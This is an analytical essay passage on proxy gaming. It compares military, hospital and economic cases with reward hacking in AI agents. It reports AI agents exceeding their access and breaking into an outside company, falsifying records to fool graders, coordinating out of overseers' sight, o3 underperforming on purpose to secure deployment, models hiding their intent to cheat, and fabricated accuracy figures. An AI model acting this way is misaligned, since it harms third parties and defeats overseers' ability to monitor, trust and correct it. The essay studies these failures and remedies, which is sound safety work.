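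Other figures sometimes showed that the body count was inflated. In Operation Speedy Express, the official count was over 10,000 enemy dead, but troops recovered only 748 weapons. An Army inspector general estimated 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties.

*Myth Body Counts Were Falsified*, a veteran's account, disputes that the counts were false. It says that a senior officer had to verify every report in the units the veteran served with, and that crews sometimes carried bodies back on their tanks for inspection. Practice may well have varied between units. An officer who inspects a body can confirm a death, but may not be able to tell whether the dead person was a fighter.

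In principle, the Army could have checked the count against the enemy's strength. If $S$ is that strength at the start of a month, $R$ the number of new men and $K$ the number lost, then

$$S_{\text{next}} = S + R - K.$$

If units exaggerate $K$, an independent estimate of $S$ should expose it, because the enemy army would shrink on paper but not in the field. But military intelligence officers later said their superiors had pressured them into producing estimates of enemy strength that they thought were too low. Comparing the two numbers reveals little when people adjust both to show the same success.

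Even an accurate count would have been a poor guide. During Operation Attleboro in autumn 1966, American units reported inflicting 1,016 casualties on an enemy division. The division stopped fighting, withdrew towards Cambodia and returned after the Americans left. Daddis points out that the operation didn't break the enemy's political hold on the province.

### Why the doubts changed nothing

In 1974 Kinnard sent a questionnaire to 173 generals who had held command in Vietnam, and 64% completed it. Jones (2026), of the US Army War College, reports that 61% of those who replied said body counts were "often inflated" and 55% called the kill ratio a misleading way to estimate progress. Kinnard later described the first result to the *Washington Post* using the stronger phrase "grossly exaggerated", so both phrases refer to the same answers. One general, quoted in History News Network's *In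 Praise of Douglas Kinnard*, wrote that many commanders filed false reports "to prevent their own relief", meaning to avoid losing their commands.

About 68 generals agreed that counts were often inflated, but their agreement doesn't show how many reports were false or by how much. They were also looking back on a war that had gone badly, which gave them a reason to find fault with its methods. But they had helped to run the system they were describing, so their answers are hard to dismiss as complaints from outsiders.

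The survey depended on a promise of anonymity. After Kinnard published the results in 1977, Westmoreland called him several times to ask which general had made a particular comment, and Kinnard refused to say. Westmoreland later sued the broadcaster CBS for libel over a documentary about enemy strength estimates. CBS subpoenaed the questionnaires for its defence, and Kinnard hired lawyers to fight the subpoena. A court can force the release of hidden records, but if this exposes people who spoke in confidence, fewer may answer the next survey.

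The survey also came a year after the last American combat units had left. Earlier doubts had not changed the measure either. HistoryNet reports that General Frederick Weyand, who commanded a division in Vietnam, told an interviewer that he didn't know its body count and "didn't care a hell of a lot". Westmoreland's successor, Creighton Abrams, thought the population's security was a better measure than the body count, but according to Daddis, Abrams never revised the metrics.

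Daddis argues that the Army used other measures besides body counts, contrary to the common view, and DocsTeach's *MACV Directive 88* describes an order from the US headquarters in Vietnam that listed 110 metrics. The monthly progress reports covered topics from air sorties to road security, but few people analysed them for trends. Commanders also never agreed whether their main task was to defeat North Vietnamese units or to protect villages from insurgents. Body counts were of some use in judging progress on the first task but very little on the second. Without agreement on the true goal, critics could discredit the proxy but had no obvious replacement to offer.

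### What a developer can do that a ministry cannot

A developer can consult its logs instead of waiting for later accounts such as the retired generals' questionnaire answers. It can also save the weights at intervals as *checkpoints* and restore an earlier version. The table compares the developer's main tools with their nearest equivalents in an institution.

| Developer's tool | Nearest institutional equivalent | Main advantage | Main weakness |
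|---|---|---|---|
| Complete logs | Audit of records | Includes acts that staff would leave out of a return | Someone has to read them |
| Replayed runs | None | Can change one detail and see what difference it makes | A replay can differ from the original setting |
| Planted tests | Surprise inspection | Can run hundreds of times | The model may recognise a test |
| Inspection of internal activity | Staff interviews | Can detect awareness that the model never wrote down | Hard to interpret |
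| Retraining | New rules, dismissals or court penalties | Affects every copy made from the new weights | May hide a habit instead of removing it |

Patient surveys are harder to reproduce for an agent training on an artificial task, because it serves no one outside the task who could report bad results. A doctor brings professional norms from outside the hospital, but a model's equivalents are trained habits, which the reward being gamed can also weaken.

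After the July incident, OpenAI searched the reasoning, actions and outputs of millions of past runs. The search helped explain why agents had turned to the message board. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. The reviewers also found that agents were more likely to join the board when OpenAI had let them reason for longer. A ministry could hardly reconstruct years of conversations in its hospitals this way.

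### Records that nobody read in time

OpenAI's own timeline shows how long an organisation can hold the evidence without understanding it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and sees agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | After a security alert, responders trace suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test and advise that it need not stop |
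| 5 July | Responders find that agents have gained administrator control of the software store |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents start a new message board in the rebuilt store |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
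| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate another run of the same test |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and blocks the test |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

The new board had been active for 12 days before OpenAI made the connection. The agents tried to tamper with records, but OpenAI found no attempt that altered the logs its graders or monitors see. At that time, OpenAI used automated monitoring of models' reasoning mainly on its internal programming work, and less on research tests like this one.

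Reading the logs sooner might not have been enough. By late June, responders knew about the improvised message board and let the test continue. In early July, others repaired the break-in, but the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand that agents were communicating or why it mattered. The scheduling violations at Phoenix also continued after regional officials knew about them.

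OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI designed the system after learning what had happened and can't show how well it would catch something unfamiliar. A new rule may matter more. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Under that rule, the responders in June would have had to justify letting the test continue.

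### Withdrawing and repairing a model

By 23 July OpenAI had shut down the known work involving this family of models and blocked access to their weights. Six days later it found another version still in use and shut that down too. It also stopped work on models derived from the research model, because they could have inherited its behaviour.

A health minister cannot close every hospital that shares a bad practice, because patients need somewhere to go. OpenAI could act quickly partly because only a few of its own staff used the research model. Withdrawing a model that millions of customers rely on would be harder, but if an earlier version could do the same work, it would still be easier than closing hospitals.

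Gaming can continue after the model that produced it is removed, because other models can use what its runs left behind. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in the software store, and used them to regain administrator access. Similarly, a hospital's improper procedure can remain in the manual after its author has gone.

A developer can also try to repair the model. OpenAI plans to make wider use of reward models that identify and discourage misconduct during training, and to set thresholds for intervening. But penalising misconduct can teach a model to hide its plans. Anthropic's experiment on reward hacking also showed that a repair can work in chat but fail when the model acts as an agent, so a developer has to test a repair in situations that the retraining didn't cover.

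Some of that work may not need human researchers. In an August 2026 study, automated researchers mitigated ten alignment failures. Speeding up repairs this way would help with failures that someone has already identified, but a developer still has to notice the others.

Changing the instructions and the software around a model is quicker than changing its weights. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production set-up could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. Instructions don't always help this much. The rule added in *BAITBENCH*, for example, reduced hacking only slightly.

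### How should a test count cheating?

Even after they detect gaming, the people in charge have to decide what the score means. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored cheating.

The way cheating is scored can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose that in 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length, a model succeeds honestly in 40, cheats in 30 and fails in 30. Counting the cheating as failure gives a success rate of 40%, and counting it as success gives 70%. Leaving out the attempts where the model cheated gives 40 out of 70, or 57%. The first method puts the time horizon below this length, and the other two put it above.

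None of the three methods shows how well the model would have done without cheating. Counting every cheat as a failure can make the model look less capable than it is, because it may have cheated on some tasks it could have solved. Counting cheats as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Leaving them out gives an accurate success rate only if the model would have solved those tasks as often as the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly on hard tasks.

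When the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, a small change in that rate can also change the estimate a lot. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the 270-hour figure reflects the weakness of the test more than the model's ability. The developer can still go back to each attempt and try to prevent the cheating in a new run. Bevan and Hood did not have that option when they tried to work out how much of the improvement in English waiting times was genuine.

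### Who reports on a group of copies?

A large organisation has some protection against secrecy because its members differ. Suppose 700 people take part in wrongdoing and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.995^{700} \approx 0.97.$$

Colleagues influence each other, so their chances of reporting a problem aren't fully independent. Those chances are much more closely linked among copies of one model. If training has left the model with almost no tendency to report, every copy shares that, so adding more helps little. Their runs still differ, since a few agents in July at least considered telling a human.

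Developers could make such reports more likely by giving agents a clear way to reach a person and training them to use it when other agents break the rules. In July, some agents believed that reporting wasn't their job, and a reporting line alone would not have changed that belief.

Another option is to give the job to a separate model. OpenAI tried a model that reviews risky actions before an agent takes them. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each July run tested. Such a reviewer faces no retaliation from colleagues and doesn't depend on agents to report problems. It may still miss what the agents missed if its training was similar, and GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the agents' point of view when it helped to investigate them. In July, an outside organisation, Hugging Face, disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI connected it with OpenAI's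 agents.

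## Where does reasoning from institutions to AI go wrong?

People who write about AI often predict its behaviour from that of armies, hospitals and companies. Written out in full, their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Institutions game proxies.
2. They do so because of optimisation pressure on an imperfect measure.
3. Training puts learned systems under optimisation pressure on imperfect measures.
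4. Therefore learned systems will game proxies in the same way.

The evidence that institutions game proxies is strong, although many don't. The premise about training follows from how reinforcement learning works. The claim that pressure is the cause is doubtful. The words "in the same way" are also doubtful, because a learned system might game a proxy as readily as a hospital does and still react quite differently to a fine, an inspection or a new rule.

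### From rat tails to rewards

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) argues that gaming has the same underlying cause wherever it appears. It opens with Hanoi in 1902, where the French colonial government, worried about plague, paid a bounty for dead rats and later, as the corpses piled up, for tails alone. Residents handed in thousands of tails. Officials then noticed live rats without tails, and some people began breeding rats for the bounty. When the scheme ended, the breeders released their rats and the city's rat population surged.

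The explanation depends on how each action affects the proxy (tails handed in) and the goal (fewer rats). Killing a rat and handing in its tail serves both. Blocking a sewer pipe would reduce the number of rats but earn nothing, while breeding rats earns money but increases their number. A bounty on tails therefore draws people away from blocking pipes and towards breeding rats.

John and colleagues argue that this pressure arises whenever the proxy has consequences for the agent and the situation is complex enough that some ways of raising the proxy bypass the goal. Neither condition requires intention. Newborn opossums, for example, have to crawl to a teat to survive, and one researcher counted 18 of them competing for 13 teats. The race works as a test of quality, but a weak newborn with overdeveloped forearms can beat a healthier one. Like the CoastRunners boat, it does this without any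 plan to cheat.

The journal printed the paper with commentaries from other researchers. In their reply, *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity*, Braganza, John and colleagues (2024) concluded that the commentaries had confirmed their main claim, that all these cases reflect one core phenomenon, which they call *proxy failure*. But they were judging the reception of their own theory, and they had been more cautious in the original paper, where they wrote that the link between complexity and proxy failure still needed rigorous testing and that it was unclear what a formal model of the shared mechanism would look like.

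It can also be hard to tell a proxy from a goal. In a commentary printed with the paper, George Ainslie argues that the brain rewards addiction and sensible choices in the same way, so only the time course of a preference distinguishes them. Similarly, artificial sweeteners trigger taste receptors that evolved to detect sugar without supplying any, but this is what a dieter wants. Developers and ministries can at least say what they want, which makes AI an easier case than the brain.

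Even if institutions and learned systems share a mechanism, this supports only a weaker conclusion than the one in the argument. John and colleagues say that pressure leads to failure only when nothing counterbalances it, so we can conclude only that learned systems will *tend* to game their proxies. John and colleagues also treat reinforcement, competition and selection as analogous processes. That is reasonable for predicting eventual behaviour, but it leaves out whether foresight or selection produces that behaviour.

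*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares specifying an AI's goal to writing a law with no loopholes. People with something to gain often work hard to satisfy the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. Similarly, an AI with a great deal of computing power for planning might turn a small ambiguity in its instructions into serious harm. The comparison works well for the rules, since neither a law nor a reward can cover every case, but it is weaker for whoever exploits them. A tax avoider wants to keep his money before he reads the tax code, whereas a policy at the start of training may have no comparable interest.

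### Contracts with gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare rewards with contracts rather than laws. A *complete contingent contract* would state what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance. People can rarely write one. Even a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten. Rewards have gaps for similar reasons.

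| Why contracts have gaps | Equivalent in reward design |
|---|---|
| The parties can't foresee every circumstance | The designer overlooks side effects |
| Drafting more terms costs time and money | Engineering a fuller reward costs time and money |
| A court couldn't verify some of what matters | Nobody knows how to make a system learn some of what matters |
| The parties expect to renegotiate | The developer expects to revise the reward |

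Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Yet people manage to work under incomplete contracts all the time. Suppose a worker's pay depends only on how many boxes she carries across a room, and a vase is in her way. A robot with the same reward, trained in an empty room, would knock the vase over. The worker walks round it because she understands that her contract has an implied term against breaking things. If she ignored that term, she might have to pay for the vase, lose her job or feel ashamed.

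A fixed rule against breaking things couldn't replace this understanding. If the boxes contain medical equipment for badly injured patients, most people would want the worker to ignore the vase, but patients who believe the vase is sacred might not. The worker has to predict what the people around her would condemn and care about it.

A simple inequality separates these two abilities. An agent takes a shortcut if

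$$g > wp,$$

where $g$ is what it gains, $p$ is its estimate of the probability that people would judge the shortcut wrong, and $w$ is how much weight it gives to that judgement. The robot in the example has no estimate of $p$ at all. Language models have learned a great deal about human norms from text, so their estimates can be good. For example, o3 could tell METR that one of its plans to cheat went against the user's intention.

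But knowing a norm doesn't make an agent give it any weight. If $g$ is 1 and $p$ is 0.95, the agent takes the shortcut whenever $w$ is below about 1.05. A clearer rule that raises $p$ to 1 lowers that threshold only to 1, so very few agents change their behaviour. This would explain why an explicit rule in *BAITBENCH* made agents much more likely to question their shortcuts but reduced hacking only slightly.

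The agents may also have had reason to think that the usual norms didn't apply. The instructions in BAITBENCH were to get the best possible score, and those in ExploitGym were to break into programs. People do many things in a chess match or a security exercise that would be wrong elsewhere, so $p$ may be lower than the researchers assume.

Language models therefore make the comparison with people closer than it was in 2018. An agent that understands a norm and violates it is more like an Army officer signing a false form than a robot that ignores a vase. But the officer also has a career and a reputation, and may feel shame. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought it would be difficult to apply outside penalties to AI, and suggested building in an equivalent of guilt, a loss attached to any action that people would probably condemn. Developers can try to do this through training, but training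 can also reduce the weight $w$ if condemned actions keep earning reward.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also distinguish *weakly strategic* systems from *strongly strategic* ones. A weakly strategic system, such as the CoastRunners boat, has a reward that differs from what people want, so it can do well at their expense. A strongly strategic system would also protect its reward, for example by resisting changes to it or manipulating people. In 2018 nobody knew whether such systems would exist. The language-model agents of 2026 seem to fall between the two. In one test, o3 sometimes underperformed because a high score would have blocked its deployment, and the agents in the July incident falsified records to fool a scorer. Both cases show planning around oversight, but neither is a sustained attempt to stop a developer from retraining the model.

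### Does gaming imply a hidden motive?

When a bank manager opens phony accounts, investigators look for what she gained. Reasoning the same way about AI leads to the mistaken conclusion that a system that games its tests must secretly want something. This assumes that gaming comes from a private interest, which conflicts with the original argument that it comes from pressure on an imperfect measure. Pressure alone was enough in the cases of the boat and the opossum. Even in the NHS, junior staff made some of the improper changes to waiting lists because they were following an incorrect procedure.

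As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note, human employees have their own goals, so employers have to give them a reason to put the employer's interests first. An AI system gets its goal from its designer, so in principle the two share that goal and conflict only where the reward the designer wrote differs from what the designer wants. A developer who treats every exploit as evidence of a secret plan will therefore be too alarmed, and may look for hidden aims when the fault is a badly written test.

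A system without selfish motives can still do harm. The agents in the July incident had no salary or promotion at stake, yet hundreds of them joined an attack on an outside company. The belief-changing experiments on o3 also suggest that training can produce a model that aims at its grader's approval. Such a model may not benefit from approval in any way a person would recognise, but it can still act against what its developer wants.

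### Will penalties deter it?

A fine deters a manager because she can foresee it and would rather keep the money. Expecting a penalty to deter a learned system in the same way assumes that the system also foresees penalties and has something to lose. A model has no savings or pension, and most penalties reach it only as lower rewards in training. The penalty then becomes part of the measure, and the model can game it like the rest. When OpenAI penalised a model for revealing in its reasoning that it intended to cheat, the model learned to cheat without revealing its intention.

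A language model that reads about a penalty can respond before any training, but it may not become more honest. The agents in July expected a reviewer to check how they had obtained their answers, and many falsified records as a result. People do this too. Under the earlier inequality, a manager deciding whether to game can avoid the penalty either by staying honest or by making herself harder to catch.

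Developers don't have to rely on deterrence, because they can change what a model is disposed to do, so a model that nobody can punish isn't necessarily beyond control. In OpenAI's experiment, a modest amount of the penalty improved behaviour. Anthropic reduced a model's wider misconduct without a penalty, by openly permitting the cheating during training.

Economists also suggest selling the business to the agent, a remedy that doesn't depend on catching the agent cheating. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair, which gives them a reason to mislead customers about what needs repairing. A mechanic who owned the garage would also bear the cost of losing the customers he cheated. The equivalent for an AI system is to reward it for the wider results of its work. For example, the reward for a program that tags photographs on a social network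 might also depend on the network's size, advertising revenue and publicity.

Google's photo-tagging software labelled black people as gorillas, which probably hurt the company. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe Google as an artificial agent, like its software, but one that has reason to avoid such mistakes because of its employees' ethics and the reactions of consumers, investors and advertisers. The comparison between a company and an AI system fails here because a company contains people and depends on others, and many of them will object to things that its targets don't mention. A tagging program would have to get the same restraint from its reward. Adding more measures to the reward would help, but each is another proxy, and training usually has to score an action long before its effect on the company's reputation appears.

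### Societies have survived gaming so far

The Soviet Union lasted for decades even though its factories gamed their targets, and England's hospitals kept treating patients throughout the star-ratings era. Anyone who infers from these cases that people will also survive gaming by AI is assuming that whatever limits the damage from institutions will also limit the damage from learned systems.

John and colleagues describe one such limit. A company might judge its sales department by revenue, while the department judges its staff by the number of phone calls they make. Staff can then cut calls short to make more of them, even if this loses sales. As revenue falls, the department's managers have a reason to stop the practice, and if nobody does, the company may go bankrupt. Competition between companies therefore restrains gaming at every level within them. John and colleagues call this effect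 a *proxy cascade*.

Bankruptcy protects the economy by destroying the company, which works because other companies can take over its customers. The equivalent in nature is harsher, since a bird species may face a higher risk of extinction if its females prefer males with very cumbersome ornaments. Reasoning from survival is also biased, because anyone making the argument belongs to a society that has survived so far.

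Separate institutions matter because their failures can be independent. Suppose 100 hospitals each have a 5% chance of a disastrous failure this year because of gaming. If the failures are independent, about five hospitals will fail and the others can take their patients. Now suppose all 100 rely on copies of one model, and there is a 5% chance that a shared flaw will make them all fail. The expected number of failures is still five, but if the shared flaw causes a failure, no hospital will be left to take patients. The difference might not show up in many years of ordinary results.

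Bengio and colleagues worry about a more serious failure, in which people permanently lose control of AI agents. They point out that an AI system can run many copies of itself in parallel and exchange information quickly between them. Since the harm could be extreme and nobody knows how likely it is, they call for precaution. Their argument is mainly about future systems with superhuman abilities, and a model that cheats on a programming test isn't evidence that disaster is near. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof of unlimited harm assumes complete optimisation. The history of institutions can't settle how likely this loss of control is, because it contains no agent with the abilities Bengio and colleagues have in mind.

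### Is it enough to close each loophole?

In a story that John and colleagues describe as apocryphal, planners rewarded a Soviet factory for the number of nails it made, and it produced millions of flimsy ones. When the planners rewarded weight instead, the factory made a single enormous nail. John and colleagues call this kind of contest a *proxy treadmill*, in which agents find a way round the measure, the regulator responds, and the agents find another way round.

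A similar contest takes place in pregnancy, though no mother or embryo planned it. In primates, mothers' bodies once relied on a hormone as a sign of a viable embryo. That hormone became a poor guide after embryos evolved one that mimics it. Embryos now produce far more of the mimic than they once did, mothers' bodies require more of it, and the molecule has changed so that it stays in the blood longer.

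Closing each loophole has often not been enough to stop institutions from gaming proxies, so their history is not evidence that it will be enough for AI. People who infer otherwise are wrong about that history, though the comparison with AI is sound in this case. It is also a mistake to conclude that patching is useless. Drug companies have repeatedly found ways around regulations, yet medicines are much safer now than when people sold arsenic as a universal cure.

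Much depends on whether repairs keep up with new loopholes. Suppose a developer fixes 90% of the open loopholes in its training tasks each month, while new tasks add another 20. Within a few months, about two remain after each round of repairs. This is far fewer than if they accumulated, but never zero. A ministry might tolerate two obscure loopholes for years if few people knew about them, but training can turn a rare exploit into an almost constant one much sooner.

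Changing a contract normally requires the other party's agreement, and someone who benefits from the old terms can demand payment to give them up. But developers currently revise a model's reward without needing its consent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that developers might have to offer a strongly strategic system something in return for accepting a new reward. A better option might be to build a system that treats its reward as an uncertain estimate of what people want, which would give it a reason to welcome correction.

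### Can anyone inspect or rebuild the gamer?

It would be a mistake to be as pessimistic about fixing proxy gaming in AI as in institutions, because developers can inspect and rebuild a trained model using logs, replays and checkpoints. Someone reforming a hospital can't read a manager's mind, rerun last year with different targets or replace all the staff overnight.

However, access to a model doesn't guarantee control over it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between *formal authority*, the right to make a decision, and *real authority*, the capacity to put it into effect. OpenAI had formal authority over its agents throughout the attack on Hugging Face but little real authority to stop them, because it didn't yet know they were responsible.

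A principal may need information from its agent to exercise authority over it. A strongly strategic system that expected people to overrule it might therefore withhold that information. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system's willingness to ask for human input could serve as a sign of alignment, since a system loses less by being overruled if its goals already match people's. A developer would have to look at which decisions the system raised as well as how many, because it could ask only about decisions that hardly affect its goals.

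Repairing a model also calls for caution. Anthropic's experiment on reward hacking showed that a repair can look complete in chat yet change only part of the model's behaviour.

### What carries over

Impossible demands encourage gaming in both people and learned systems. False reports became routine in an Army that required more training than its companies had time for, and the agents on the July message board mostly discussed tasks that no model had ever solved. The causes partly differ, because an officer foresees the consequences of an honest report and a policy in training may not. Even so, the same remedies should help in both cases, such as removing impossible demands or crediting honest reports that a task is impossible.

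Neglect of unmeasured work also carries over from institutions to AI, because it results from what the score leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the multitask model to a self-driving car. Its developer can easily reward it for arriving quickly, but not for keeping traffic flowing smoothly by accommodating other drivers. A strong reward for speed could overwhelm any weak signal for considerate driving. According to John and colleagues, economists have repeatedly found that an easily distorted measure calls for a weaker reward, and a developer can apply that advice without deciding whether the car has motives.

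Developers are also institutions with their own targets. John and colleagues point out that whoever sets the measure at one level is often judged by someone else's measure. If managers judge a research team by its model's benchmark scores, the team has a reason not to look too closely at how the model gets them. Ordinary gaming by people could then allow gaming by a model to continue. How often this happens is unknown, but the risk doesn't depend on machines resembling people.

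### The defenders' best reply

Defenders of the analogy can accept most of these objections. Their best reply is that people can use the analogy to predict where gaming will appear, even if it can't explain how gaming works. An experienced hospital auditor who knew nothing about neural networks would be suspicious of figures staff report about themselves, records they can edit and targets nobody can meet. Each has a counterpart in AI. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made up the accuracy figures it had to report, agents in the July incident falsified records of their actions, and ExploitGym contained tasks that nobody could solve as intended.

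Predicting where gaming will occur is useful because a developer with thousands of training tasks has to decide which to inspect first. But matching cases are easy to find after the event. The theory of proxy failure is also hard to prove wrong as it stands, because pressure can explain any gaming and some constraint can explain its absence.

The analogy is also more useful for identifying risky tasks than risky agents. In Thaman's tests, models that faced the same shortcuts differed widely in how often they used them. A developer could not have predicted each model's rate from knowledge of hospitals or armies. A fairer test of the defenders' claim would be to have hospital auditors predict, before training begins, which tasks a model will game, and compare their accuracy with that of the engineers who wrote the tasks.
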